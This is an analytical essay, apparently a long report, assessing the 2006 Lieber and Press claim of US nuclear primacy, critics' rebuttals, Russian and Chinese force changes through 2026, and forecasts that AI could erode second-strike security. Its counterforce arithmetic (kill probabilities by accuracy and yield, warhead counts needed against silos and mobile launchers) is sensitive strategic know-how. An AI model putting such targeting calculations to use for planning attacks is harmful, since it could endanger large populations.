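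Blair and Chen were more worried about accuracy. Public estimates of CEP for American missiles varied by 30 per cent or more, and they thought Lieber and Press had chosen optimistic ones. If the missiles also performed 20 per cent worse in war than in tests, the real CEP might be 40 to 50 per cent above the model's starting figure. Blair and Chen expected the chance of destroying silos to fall sharply in that case.

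Whether it would plummet depends on the warhead. The next table applies the kill-probability formula to a silo hardened to 2,000 psi. The starting CEP of 100 metres is an illustration, not the figure in the model.

| CEP | One half-megaton warhead | One warhead of a fifth that yield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 m | 99.8% | 88% |
| 120 m | 99% | 77% |
| 150 m | 94% | 61% |

A 50 per cent error in the assumed accuracy only slightly reduces the larger warhead's effectiveness, because it is more accurate than it needs to be, but greatly reduces the smaller one's. Since the model assigns the best weapons to the silos, the accuracy assumption is probably not the model's weakest point. Still, at a CEP of 150 metres, about one of the 250 silos would survive even if two perfectly reliable half-megaton warheads were used against each, and one silo could hold an SS-18 with ten warheads.

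### What Lieber and Press claimed

Lieber and Press described the United States as "on the verge" of primacy, even though they modeled an attack with the forces of the day. The two are consistent because they assumed peacetime conditions in the model and thought an attack on Russian forces already on alert would probably fail.

| | Russia | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surprise attack in peacetime | Good chance of success in 2006 | Could succeed in 2006 |
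| Attack on alerted forces | Would probably fail in 2006 | Could succeed in 2006 |
| Trend | Growing vulnerability unless Moscow changed course | American first-strike capability for "a decade or more" |

Lieber and Press added that a U.S. first strike was not guaranteed to succeed and was not likely to happen. Their claim about China came closest to a dated forecast, since it implied that China would still lack a secure second-strike force in about 2016.

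Lieber and Press hardly needed a model to make their case on China. China had 18 ICBMs that could reach the whole United States, all at fixed sites and each with one warhead. Crews stored the warheads separately and kept the missiles empty, because the liquid fuel corroded them after 24 hours. Fuelling took about two hours, and China had no advanced warning system. One of its two missile submarines had sunk, and the other had never left Chinese waters and was out of service. Lieber and Press calculated that China would need nearly a thousand decoy silos to make an attack as difficult as one on Russia.

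China was developing a mobile missile, the DF-31, but with a range of about 8,000 kilometres it could hit the mainland United States only from a mountainous corner of north-eastern China with few good roads. In their later letter, Lieber and Press expected the longer-range DF-31A to be the first fairly survivable Chinese missile that could threaten the United States effectively. They doubted that China would have a secure force soon, partly because American intelligence had been saying for decades that the DF-31 was about to be deployed.

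### Were the Russian missiles really at home?

The mobile missiles were the most disputed input. Lieber and Press wrote that these missiles "rarely patrol". Podvig replied on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, that outsiders knew very little about patrol rates. He said there was some evidence that up to 25 per cent of the missiles were supposed to be in the field in peacetime. He thought the real share was probably lower but saw no reason to assume it was zero. Lieber and Press answered in the comments that a few experts had told them of periods when no mobile missile seemed to be on patrol. They also pointed out that Podvig's draft paper on an American attack assumed that most of the missiles were in garrison and that the United States had located the rest.

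Blair and Chen had asked people with access to intelligence, who told them instead that at least one Russian mobile missile regiment, often two and occasionally three were in the field at any time, each with nine missiles. If the United States had a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each launcher, it would destroy all nine in one regiment about 63 per cent of the time and all 18 from two regiments about 40 per cent of the time. Nobody had published evidence that its chances were nearly that high for each launcher.

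The submarine assumption was safer. Russian missile submarines made three patrols in 2005. If each lasted 78 days, as was typical in the 1980s, Russia had no missile submarine on patrol for at least 131 days that year, even if no two patrols overlapped. An attacker free to choose the date could have caught all of them in port. Blair and Chen dismissed this scenario as a product of mathematical modelling, arguing that no president would wait for a gap in Russian patrols and then start a nuclear war.

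They concluded that between a handful and tens of Russian mobile weapons would survive, rather than none. This range is also a judgement, but it is better supported by evidence than an estimate of zero, at least for the Topols.

### The argument over warning

Lieber and Press wrote that Russia's radar network had a large gap facing the Pacific, and that if American submarines fired from there, Russian leaders probably "would not know of the attack until the warheads detonated". Podvig called this scenario impossible because missiles fired from the Pacific could not reach all the targets that a first strike would have to destroy, and most would pass through radar beams on the way.

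The authors then published maps of missile trajectories to support their claim of a gap in Russia's radar coverage. Podvig reported in *Nuclear primacy again* (2006), a later post on his site, that he could not reproduce them. Nearly every missile he simulated from the same places was visible to the radars at Pechora or Mishelevka. He noticed that their map placed the Pechora radar too far north and gave it a field of view of less than 90 degrees, when he believed the true figure was 110. Even if the gap existed, a radar near Moscow would detect a missile heading for the ICBM base at Dombarovskiy about 12 minutes before it landed. Russia could always have expected roughly the same warning of a missile launched from a submarine off Norway.

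Podvig probably had the stronger argument here, and Lieber and Press conceded that his new information might make the gap smaller. But they argued that the United States could reserve submarine missiles for eastern targets and attack western ones with stealth bombers and cruise missiles. They also thought Russian leaders distrusted their own warning system too much to launch in response to its warnings.

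Blair and Chen also accepted the assumption that Russia could not launch in time, but for a different reason. They expected so large an attack to set off the Russian alarm early, but thought an accurate Trident II could arrive before Russian leaders could detect it, decide and fire. However, they estimated the American time advantage at somewhere between seconds and a few minutes. Russia had built and rehearsed a system for launching quickly, and a cautious American planner would have to assume that it might work. Wirtz objected that ruling out a Russian launch in advance means assuming most of the American success before calculating anything. His criticism is fair, because no kill-probability formula can estimate what a Russian president would do in 12 minutes.

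### Surprise and crisis

Wirtz's strongest objection was that the United States would hardly ever have both the ability and a reason to disarm Russia at the same time. It might have the technical ability in normal times, when it would have no reason to try. A crisis might give it a reason, but Russia would then send submarines to sea and move missiles out of their garrisons.

The model's result also depended on the United States preparing without Russia noticing. Blair and Chen pointed out that American bombers stood unarmed in peacetime. Crews needed at least 12 hours to get the first ones ready and about 72 hours for most of the force. Crews also had to load weapons, move refuelling aircraft and set up communications. These preparations would be very hard to hide during a crisis, when Russian intelligence would be watching most closely.

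Lieber and Press conceded on Podvig's site that an attack out of the blue was very unlikely, and that Russia could reduce its vulnerability by alerting its forces. They replied to Wirtz that great powers do not usually leave their forces open to surprise attack, least of all a country that Germany had invaded without warning in June 1941. They also expected dispersal to give less protection in future, because Russian submarine crews rarely went to sea and were losing the skill to avoid American forces hunting them, and because the United States was working on better ways to find mobile missiles.

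Lieber and Press also replied that a weaker state's vulnerability could be dangerous even if nobody planned an attack. If that state began to disperse its missiles in a crisis, the United States might mistake this for preparation to fire, or see its last chance to strike before the missiles were hidden. Blair and Chen agreed that the hours of dispersal would be dangerous, but they thought Lieber and Press ignored that the crisis would become more stable once some missiles were safely hidden.

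Wirtz was right about Russia in 2006, when a few simple orders would have restored its ability to retaliate. His objection is weaker for China. Lieber and Press argued that China's few long-range missiles would be vulnerable even if crews had fuelled and armed them.

### Trusting a result of zero

The model predicted that no Russian weapons would survive, so if it was wrong about one submarine or one regiment of Topols, the United States might lose several cities. The authors tested for errors in its assumptions about accuracy, reliability and hardness, but a president would have had more reason to worry about whether intelligence had found every launcher.

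Wirtz used older studies to estimate casualties. One had found that a larger attack on Soviet nuclear forces, with 4,108 warheads, would kill or injure 25 to 54 million people. He expected the attack modeled in 2006 to come near the low end of that range. Another study had estimated that 100 one-megaton warheads aimed at American cities could quickly kill 25 to 66 million people. Russia might also retaliate against bases in Europe and Japan with some of its hundreds of shorter-range nuclear weapons, which the modeled attack did not target.

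He added that the United States would use up nearly its whole arsenal and fall behind Britain, France or China. Lieber and Press corrected him, noting that more than 350 deployed warheads would be left for immediate use and over 1,000 would be ready within days. They also denied his charge that the model assumed perfect weapons.

Lieber and Press's examples of leaders who gambled in 1914, 1941 and the 1950s are weak evidence about an American president in 2006, who had no comparable quarrel with Russia. They could not imagine a near-term crisis with Russia serious enough for nuclear threats. They modelled Russia because it was the hardest case, and they believed the American improvements were probably meant for China.

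Blair and Chen thought an attack on the Russian command system was more likely to succeed than the attack in the model. But that system had been vulnerable for decades, so its weakness could not support the claim that the balance had only recently shifted. They argued that Russia's overall vulnerability had changed little since the early 1990s. Even then, Russia struggled to keep one submarine on patrol and one or two regiments of mobile missiles in the field, and the United States had more warheads to attack with.

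### Did Washington want primacy?

Lieber and Press argued that the United States was deliberately seeking primacy. Their best evidence was a new fuze for the W-76, the most common submarine warhead. The old fuze could detonate the warhead only well above the ground, while the new one would also be able to detonate it at ground level, which is much better for destroying silos. The United States planned to put the new fuze on more than a thousand warheads. Lieber and Press could see no other use for so many, since the country already had over a thousand warheads that could attack the bunkers of terrorists or smaller states.

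An exchange of letters followed that September in *Nuclear Exchange* (Flory, Payne and colleagues, 2006). Peter Flory, an assistant secretary of defense, wrote that the article contained so many errors that his department had to correct the record. According to Blair and Chen, the official case was that the United States was cutting its forces and keeping them only for retaliation. Keith Payne, a former defence official, cited declassified documents to show that by the mid-1960s Washington had given up the idea of winning a nuclear war.

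Others offered less flattering explanations. Tom Sauer, in his letter to International Security, blamed weapons laboratories and mid-level officials who had blocked the deep cuts wanted by Les Aspin, President Clinton's first defense secretary. Podvig thought the armed forces kept building more accurate weapons because they had learned to do so in the Cold War. Lieber and Press replied that every administration since the 1960s had approved better counterforce weapons, and that this continuity suggested a strategy.

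Blair and Chen gave the most useful evidence. American war plans had long required destroying 70 to 90 per cent of the targets in each of four categories, including nuclear forces. To meet such requirements, the 1991 plan aimed 69 warheads at a single radar near Moscow. The planners who set these goals did not expect to destroy everything. But once Russia stopped dispersing its forces, the same plans and weapons could achieve a nearly complete disarming strike without any new decision in Washington.

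The arms control record is consistent with the view that the government wanted an advantage but did not necessarily expect primacy. The Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001) summarises American military studies that advised keeping the most capable American systems, "including first strike", while reducing the most threatening Russian ones. In 2016 Lieber and Press revised their claim about intent, writing that Washington sought to defeat enemy nuclear forces by many means, not only with nuclear weapons. More importantly, Podvig had argued in 2006 that the capability was no less real or dangerous if nobody had set out to build it.

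### What the advantage might be worth

Lieber and Press did not claim to know whether primacy would bring political benefits, but they gave one example of how it might. If the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan, it could privately warn China not to alert its nuclear forces, and threaten to destroy them if it did. That would keep Chinese nuclear weapons out of the war, but it would risk starting a nuclear war. Press favoured a more restrained foreign policy and thought the dangers of primacy probably outweighed the benefits.

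Blair and Chen argued that if Russia had been vulnerable since the early 1990s, the predicted arms race and nuclear tension should already have followed, and they had not. China had lived with a far larger American advantage for four decades and had kept both its small arsenal and its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. These cases help show whether vulnerability causes conflict by itself, but they show little about how primacy would work in a serious crisis, because the United States and Russia had no such crisis in those years.

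The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) disputes the common claim that nuclear superiority gave one side leverage in the Cuban missile crisis, the 1969 Sino-Soviet border conflict, the 1973 Arab-Israeli war and the Kargil crisis between India and Pakistan.

### The reaction in Moscow

The Foreign Affairs article alarmed Russians far more than its authors' standing would explain. A confidential cable of 31 March, U.S. Embassy Moscow's *U.S. Nuclear Primacy Article Hits a Nerve* (2006), reported that a deputy foreign minister and the Kremlin's foreign policy adviser had each raised it with Ambassador William Burns, who told them it misrepresented American policy. Many Russians accepted that the article was not an official statement but suspected that someone in Washington had sponsored it, or at least agreed with it.

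In public, Russian officials defended their forces. Defence minister Sergei Ivanov called the article "not serious". Nikolai Solovtsov, the commander of the rocket forces, responded to its suggestion that missile defences could shield the United States after a first strike by saying Russia could build missiles to get past any such system. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general who had advised the Soviet leadership against planning a strike on American silos, thought the article exaggerated Russia's inability to deter an attack, but that its account of general decay was closer to the truth.

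Former Russian prime minister Yegor Gaidar wrote in the Financial Times on 29 March that the article had an "explosive effect" and could hardly have been better designed to push Russia and China into cooperating on missiles and nuclear technology. Lieber and Press replied two days later that he was blaming the messenger and had not disputed their facts. Alexei Arbatov, a former member of parliament who advised Russia's Security Council, told American diplomats that the idea of nuclear blackmail resonated strongly in the defence ministry. He expected any American attempt at such blackmail to make Russia spend more on its arsenal.

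Sauer nevertheless predicted that neither Russia nor China would do much. He thought that neither feared an American attack, that both trusted the taboo against using nuclear weapons, and that a few surviving warheads were enough for them. Lieber and Press answered that President Putin had already promised to raise defence spending, and that no government would stake its survival on another country's respect for a taboo.

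The Foreign Affairs article forecast a decade or more of American superiority because China had modernised so slowly. But in the discussion on Podvig's site that spring, Press guessed that Russia's actual response would be restrained and China's much more vigorous. If he was right about China, the forecast was too long.

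## The nuclear balance since 2006

In 2006, Lieber and Press expected Russia to become more vulnerable to an American first strike unless Moscow changed course, and China to stay vulnerable for a decade or more. Moscow did change course, though slowly. China's arsenal grew little for more than a decade and then roughly doubled in five years.

### Russia rebuilds a smaller force

The most detailed public counts of both arsenals appear in the Nuclear Notebook, which researchers at the Federation of American Scientists write for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The table compares figures from the Bulletin's *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) with those in *World nuclear forces, 2006* (Kile, Fedchenko and Kristensen, 2006).

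| Russian forces | January 2006 | Early 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warheads for long-range forces | 3,352 | 2,606, of which about 1,796 deployed |
| ICBMs in silos | 242 | 126 |
| Mobile ICBMs | 270 | 198 |
| Warheads the mobile ICBMs can carry | 270 | 558 |
| Missile submarines | 12 | 13 |
| Missiles on those submarines | 192 | 208 |
| Heavy bombers | 78 | 60 |

Russia has about half as many silos as in 2006, which makes an attacker's task easier. It also has fewer mobile missiles, but most are now the Yars, which entered service in 2010 and can carry three warheads instead of the old Topol's one. A regiment of nine Yars launchers that escaped an attack could fire up to 27 warheads, compared with nine for a Topol regiment. Russia's plans in 2006 were more modest, with 144 Topols and 15 mobile Topol-Ms expected by 2010.

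The main dispute in 2006 was over how many missiles are outside their garrisons on a given day, which launcher numbers do not show. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least five mobile divisions now have a laser called Peresvet to cover their movements, which would help the missiles that are outside. One of its purposes may be to blind spy satellites.

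Russia's missile submarine fleet has recovered from a very low point. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Reassert Russian Might, Sort Of*, it made no patrols in 2002, compared with 50 to 100 a year in the 1980s. In 2006 Russia planned to have three of its new Borei submarines by 2010, but the missile they carry did not enter service until 2014. Russia now has eight Boreis and five older boats, with one or two of each class usually under repair. New submarines improve its chance of retaliating only if they go to sea, and there is only patchy evidence of what the working boats do. Japan's navy spotted a Borei in the La Perouse Strait for the first time in September 2025, and Britain said in 2023 that it was tracking Russian submarines on unusual routes.

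Russia has also repaired much of its warning network. It gained a new radar near St Petersburg at the end of 2006, built several more over the following decade, and began launching a new series of warning satellites in 2015. Its silo and submarine missiles stay ready to launch within minutes. Its 2024 nuclear policy lists reliable data on a ballistic missile attack as a reason to use nuclear weapons. American planners therefore have less reason than in 2006 to assume that Russia would wait for the first explosions before launching.

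Other parts of the programme have gone badly. Russia meant to introduce a new heavy missile, the Sarmat, in 2018. A test in September 2024 badly damaged the test silo, and no Sarmat was on duty by March 2026, though a flight test succeeded that May. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks deploying even 30 could take about ten years. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used drones to destroy seven Tu-95s at two air bases, about a tenth of Russia's heavy bombers. Russia then moved most of its surviving Tu-95s to a base in the far east.

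### China's slow start and rapid build-up

In early 2006 the Federation of American Scientists put the Chinese stockpile at about 200 warheads. Ten years later, *Chinese nuclear forces* (Kile and Kristensen) put it at about 260. By mid-2026 it had reached about 620, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

| Chinese forces | 2006 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
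| Warheads | About 200 | About 620 |
| Silos and other fixed launchers for ICBMs that can reach the continental United States | 18 | 343, many still empty |
| Mobile launchers for such ICBMs | 0 | 132 |
| Missile submarines in regular service | 0 | 6, with 72 missiles |
| Warning satellites | 0 | Probably 5 |

China first introduced new mobile missiles, starting in 2006 with the DF-31, which could not reach the continental United States. The longer-range DF-31A, which can reach most of it, followed in 2007. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese Nuclear Arsenal Increased by 25 Percent Since 2006, Pentagon Report Indicates* noted that China was then deploying fewer than ten. A larger mobile missile, the DF-41, entered service in 2020.

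In March 2020 China began building three silo fields in its northern deserts, with 320 silos about three kilometres apart. It is also raising the number of silos for its older liquid-fuelled DF-5 from 18 to 48. The Pentagon reported in 2025 that China had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of the new silos. Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial satellite images and found no sign of loading on that scale, though crews could have loaded the missiles unseen. In early 2024 American intelligence reported that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not work properly. That spring, camouflage covers appeared over more than 30 silos in one field, probably to hide repairs.

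China is also preparing to launch its missiles before an incoming attack lands. The Pentagon says Chinese missile forces practise this, and that China probably had five early-warning satellites by early 2025. In a November 2021 exercise, the umpires told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes. The standard drill was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his crews to launch from their current position.

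China's main weakness is that it keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, away from the missiles. Kristensen and colleagues estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that about 34 were on missiles in January 2026. After a surprise attack, hundreds of launchers might be unable to fire back until crews had fetched and fitted the warheads. The researchers reply that an attack would more likely follow a crisis, which would give China time to arm its missiles. They also think that no attacker could destroy every launcher hidden in tunnels across China's mountains. That is convincing for a crisis, but the surviving launchers would deter a surprise attack only if China could still get warheads to them.

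American forecasters had often expected this growth too early. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's figure for 2020 was in the low 200s. In 2021, after China had begun building the silos, the Pentagon forecast 700 deliverable warheads by 2027 and up to 1,000 by 2030. To grow from 620 to 1,000 by 2030, China would have to add about 95 a year, and the Pentagon reported in 2025 that production had slowed. Lieber and Press were therefore right in 2006 to distrust predictions of a rapid Chinese build-up, though one did come later.

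### What an attacker would face now

The attack that Lieber and Press modelled in 2006 used 2,890 American weapons. The New START treaty of 2010 then limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. (It counted every bomber as one warhead, so the real number of weapons could be somewhat higher.)

Russia has 126 missile silos and China will have 368 when it finishes building. Aiming two warheads at each silo would take 988 of the 1,550, leaving 562 for mobile missiles, submarine bases, airfields and command posts. If 80 per cent of the missiles worked and every warhead that arrived destroyed its silo, about 20 silos would survive. An attack on Russia alone would need far fewer warheads, but would leave the United States with less to deter China. James Wirtz's warning that a first strike would use up the American arsenal was exaggerated when he made it in 2007, but it is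 more plausible now.

Mobile missiles are a harder problem. The next table shows the chance of destroying every launcher, assuming that each is a separate target and that strikes succeed or fail independently.

| Chance against each launcher | China's 18 fixed ICBMs, 2006 | China's 132 mobile ICBMs, 2026 | Russia's 198 mobile ICBMs, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 40% | 0.1% | Almost nil |
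| 99% | 83% | 27% | 14% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 88% | 82% |

These figures apply to missiles that have left their garrisons. In peacetime the 132 Chinese launchers belong to only about a dozen bases, and one or two warheads could destroy every launcher parked at a base. A surprise attack on forces at their bases, the scenario that made Russia look vulnerable in 2006, is therefore still the most favourable one for an attacker. But the attacker would also have to destroy the missiles in silos before they were launched, and any submarine at sea.

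### Lieber and Press's later case

Lieber and Press became more confident over the following decade. In a 2016 article, they reported that nearly everything they had learned from analysts, officials and officers since 2006 suggested they had understated the improvement in American counterforce. Readers cannot check this evidence, because it came from private conversations.

Their one correction was about American intent. They wrote that Washington was seeking "strategic primacy", which also relied on missile defences, anti-submarine warfare, cyber attacks and conventional weapons. They said that officials who worked on regional war plans found this uncontroversial, and that most denials came from people who worked on arms control. In their view, the official aim of "defeating" weapons of mass destruction meant the same thing.

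That last inference is too strong. A government that plans to destroy a few North Korean missiles does not necessarily expect to disarm Russia, even if it uses the same phrase for both. But Lieber and Press also made the more limited argument that Moscow and Beijing would find such efforts threatening whatever Washington intended, and Russian statements about missile defence support this.

Lieber and Press set out the technical argument in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). They calculated that a single American ICBM's chance of destroying a silo hardened to 3,000 psi rose from about 54 per cent in 1985 to about 74 per cent in 2017. For a submarine missile, the chance rose from 9 per cent to 80 per cent with the most powerful warhead. Greater accuracy would now add little to the submarine missile's chance. By the kill-probability formula, a 475-kiloton warhead with a CEP of 90 metres has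 a better than 99 per cent chance of destroying such a silo if the missile works, so nearly all the remaining failures come from missile malfunctions.

Better accuracy would also allow much smaller explosions. In March 2005 the US Navy tested a Trident II with steering flaps designed to bring the warhead within about 10 metres of its target. The table applies the same formulas to a silo hardened to 2,000 psi, with a CEP of 10 metres.

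| Explosive power | Lethal radius | Chance of destroying the silo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 tons, the upper figure for the largest conventional bomb | 6 m | 24% |
| 300 tons, the smallest American nuclear weapon | 25 m | 99% |

The conventional figure is rough because the blast formula ignores that these bombs burrow before they explode. But the figure supports Lieber and Press's claim that conventional weapons need a direct hit, while a small nuclear weapon can miss by several metres and still destroy its target. They thought low-yield attacks could cause almost no fallout and far fewer deaths, which would remove one reason for a president to hold back.

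"The New Era of Counterforce" (2017) also argued that satellites, aircraft, drones and ground sensors were making mobile missiles much harder to hide, and later forecasters expect AI to speed up the search. For Russia and China, detection matters more than accuracy, but its effect is much harder to calculate. A sensor has to find a launcher, tell it apart from decoys, and pass on its position before it moves, and outsiders cannot measure how often the United States would manage all three against an alerted force.

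### The case against seeking an advantage over China

In *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016), Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter considered a more modest aim, which was to keep the American ability to limit the damage from a Chinese nuclear attack, even if the United States could not prevent all retaliation. They advised against trying because China could protect its forces as they grew, making any American advantage hard to keep. They also thought that the advantage would do little to make American threats more credible, and that trying to keep it would worsen relations and give China more reason to use its weapons early in a crisis.

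A year later, Milne reached a compatible conclusion using nuclear exchange calculations. China could already retaliate against an American attack, but the United States could still reduce the harm to itself under some conditions. Experts and former officials she interviewed in both countries generally accepted that each side was vulnerable to the other, but were much less sure that this would last. The US government had never officially decided whether to accept mutual vulnerability.

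Glaser and Fetter's argument has held up better than the case for keeping the American advantage. Milne's calculations were for a Chinese force without the 320 silos, and China's force has since grown much larger. China has also begun practising launch on warning, the kind of risky response that worried critics of American counterforce. These changes do not prove that American policy caused the build-up, because China had several other reasons for it.

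### How much was fear of a first strike?

The dates rule out one simple explanation, that the 2006 article or the debate around it set off the main programmes.

| Programme | Early step | First deployed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russian Borei submarine and its missile | First keel laid in November 1996 | 2014 |
| Russian Yars mobile ICBM | Topol-M, from which it derives, in silos from 1997 | 2010 |
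| Russian Poseidon nuclear torpedo | Underwater trials from December 2018 | Not by March 2026 |
| Chinese DF-41 mobile ICBM | Development from the late 1990s | 2020 |
| Chinese solid-fuel silo fields | Construction from March 2020 | Missile in service from 2023 |

Russia's new missiles and submarines mainly replaced Soviet ones that were wearing out, and Moscow would have needed replacements whatever it thought of American intentions. Fear of the United States may have affected which weapons it chose. In a speech on 1 March 2018, President Vladimir Putin unveiled the strangest of them, a nuclear-powered cruise missile of intercontinental range, now called Burevestnik, and the torpedo now called Poseidon. *Red Glare* (Long 2018) traces both back to the early 1980s.

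According to Long, Soviet leaders feared that the United States could destroy most of their missiles in a first strike and then stop many of the rest with a shield. Some Soviet calculations suggested that by the mid-1990s retaliation might reach only 100 American targets. A modestly effective defence could cut that to 50, and a very good one to fewer than ten. The Soviet leader Yuri Andropov considered underwater missiles that no space-based shield could stop. In 1983 American intelligence suggested that the Soviet Union might eventually build nuclear-powered cruise missiles with intercontinental range.

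The fear returned when the United States pursued national missile defence and left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In 2001, Russia's defence minister had threatened to revive "three mighty programs" from the 1980s. Long thinks it plausible, but not certain, that these included the torpedo and the cruise missile. He adds that Russia has more recently worried that precise conventional weapons could destroy much of its nuclear force, and that the West might use them to support an uprising in Russia.

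Long's history explains the fear of missile defence better than it explains a fear of being disarmed. The probable base for Burevestnik has nine launch pads right beside a known nuclear storage site, where the missiles would be easy targets in a first strike. They make more sense as a way around American defences. Sarmat is also an odd choice for a government worried mainly about a first strike, since it would put up to ten warheads in each of at most 46 known silos. Kristensen and colleagues also cite parity with the United States, national prestige, and weak conventional forces as motives for the Russian programme.

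Fear of attack explains the design of China's silo fields better than their timing. If each silo holds a missile with one warhead, an attacker who aims two warheads at each silo will use twice as many as he destroys. The fields are also beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. But China was far more exposed in 2006 than in 2020, when it began to build. Kristensen and colleagues think the decision had several causes. They list protection against a first strike, American missile defences, too much reliance on mobile missiles, the improving arsenals of Russia, India and the United States, and the wish to be a world-class military power.

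### The end of treaty limits and plans for a shield

New START expired in early February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier. Its last declaration, in September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads on 540 deployed launchers. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year. The United States rejected the offer, and a senior State Department official called the treaty a "bad deal". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, Russian officials then said they would observe the limits as long as the United States did.

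If Russia stopped observing the limits on deployed warheads, it could in theory deploy up to 60 per cent more, using warheads it already has. Loading them would take hours or days for bombers, months for submarines and several years for ICBMs. Extra warheads on submarines at sea would increase Russia's retaliation after an American attack, while those in silos would mostly make the silos more attractive targets, unless Russia launched on warning. The United States can also add warheads to its missiles and, according to Kristensen and colleagues, has decided to enlarge its arsenal. More warheads would relieve the shortage for attacking Russia and China together, but would not help the United States find mobile missiles.

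American plans for missile defence have become more ambitious. The 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California were meant to stop a small attack by a country like North Korea. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield against missiles from any country, including Russia and China. That May he said the project, by then called Golden Dome, would cost about $175 billion and should be working before his term ended in January 2029.

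If the defender fired four interceptors at each incoming warhead, the 44 interceptors could engage 11 warheads, fewer than half the number carried by a single surviving Russian Yars regiment. China has more reason to worry about them. If an attack destroyed 95 per cent of China's mobile launchers and all its other nuclear forces, the surviving launchers would carry about nine warheads, few enough for the interceptors to engage. Such an attack would have to be extraordinarily successful, and decoys could still defeat the defence.

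### Did the advantage bring leverage?

The arms talks of 2009 and 2010 are probably the best candidate for a case in which nuclear superiority helped the United States. Long records that Russia tried and failed to include missile defence, so the United States kept its freedom to build it. But it is hard to credit this to nuclear superiority, because the treaty set the same limits for both sides. Long thought that by 2018 the new weapons had strengthened Russia's bargaining position.

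The war in Ukraine looks worse for the idea. Russia invaded in 2022 despite whatever advantage the United States had, then used nuclear threats to discourage NATO from joining the fighting. Lieber and Press had warned in 2016 that states facing a stronger conventional opponent would turn to such threats. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* describes them as extending the argument in 2023. But if primacy allowed a state to make threats without fearing retaliation, Washington should have been less cautious than Moscow. Washington may have held back because it thought Russia could retaliate, or because Ukraine mattered less to it than to Russia. The war does not show which reason was more important.

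American nuclear superiority over China was greatest in the years when Beijing was least willing to discuss limits. The two governments held their first arms control consultation only in November 2023, when China's silo fields were already well advanced. There is no public evidence that an American government ever made the private threat over Taiwan that Lieber and Press imagined.

### How the 2006 forecast has fared

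The claim that the United States could disarm Russia was plausible in 2006 only for a surprise attack on forces at their home bases. It is less plausible now that Russia has new submarines, better warning and more warheads on its mobile missiles. Lieber and Press gave no date by which the United States would be able to disarm an alerted Russia, and nothing suggests that it ever could. The trend they described had begun to reverse by 2010, when the Yars missile entered service, but they had said that Russia's vulnerability would grow only if Moscow did not change course. Russia had laid the keel of the first Borei submarine ten years before they wrote, but financial problems and a change of missile had delayed the submarine so long that it was easy to discount.

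The forecast for China was much more accurate. In 2006 China probably could not be confident of being able to retaliate, and "a decade or more" was a fair estimate of how long that would last. It had about 260 warheads in 2016, the year the JL-2 missile entered service on its new submarines, and did not start building the silo fields until 2020. An attack on alerted Chinese forces would now very probably fail, though a surprise attack in peacetime might still catch most of the warheads in storage. Press also guessed correctly that China would respond much more vigorously than Russia, but the large response took about 14 years to begin. The public record shows no political benefit to the United States from its advantage during that time.

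## Forecasts that AI will end second-strike security

Since 2024 several writers have predicted that advanced AI could let one country disarm another. Most are writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all of it. Few give a date. Some predict that the leading country could build what a disarming strike needs. Others predict that it will deploy a force of satellites, drones and interceptors, or that governments will stop trusting their own deterrents whether or not anyone can destroy them.

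### How AI might expose a nuclear force

Sam Winter-Levy thinks deterrence will probably survive AI, but he described to 80,000 Hours how AI might find targets for existing weapons. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. AI could search them for mobile launchers, and photographs of Chinese launchers on parade in Beijing would help train it. At sea, AI could combine faint evidence of submarines from sonar, from detectors that sense how a steel hull disturbs the magnetic field, and from satellite radar that may pick up a wake.

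The value of faster processing against a truck is easy to calculate because the area an attacker has to cover grows with the square of the distance the truck can drive between the last sighting and the explosion. In the Cold War example, a truck at 30 kilometres an hour had about 42 minutes, and covering its possible locations took about 40 warheads. If AI eliminated the 12 minutes of retargeting, the attacker would still need about 21 because of the 30-minute flight. A missile from a nearby submarine that arrived in ten minutes would reduce that to two or three. Doubling the truck's speed would quadruple each of these warhead counts.

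Nobody can do the same calculation for submarines. *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues from the AI company OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines had gone on its first deployment. The scenario is an illustration, and the paper does not predict dates. A century of research would not necessarily make a quiet submarine detectable, because its signal may be too weak to separate from the noise of the sea. Superconductors that work at higher temperatures could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical, but the paper reports no confirmed breakthrough.

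AI might also automate research, design and production, so that the leading country could build military systems faster and more cheaply than its rival could counter them. Engineers already know roughly how to build radar satellites, undersea drones and interceptors, but no government can afford them in the numbers a disarming strike would need. The factories and thousands of satellite launches involved would be hard to hide, unlike a better way of analysing data, which could arrive suddenly and in secret.

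### What each forecast claims

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent pre-emptively. He wrote that better sensors would find even the quietest submarines, and that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would slip into the rival's country and sabotage its weapons. Robot factories could also make thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. A thousand for each of Russia's 532 long-range missiles would come to more than half a million interceptors.

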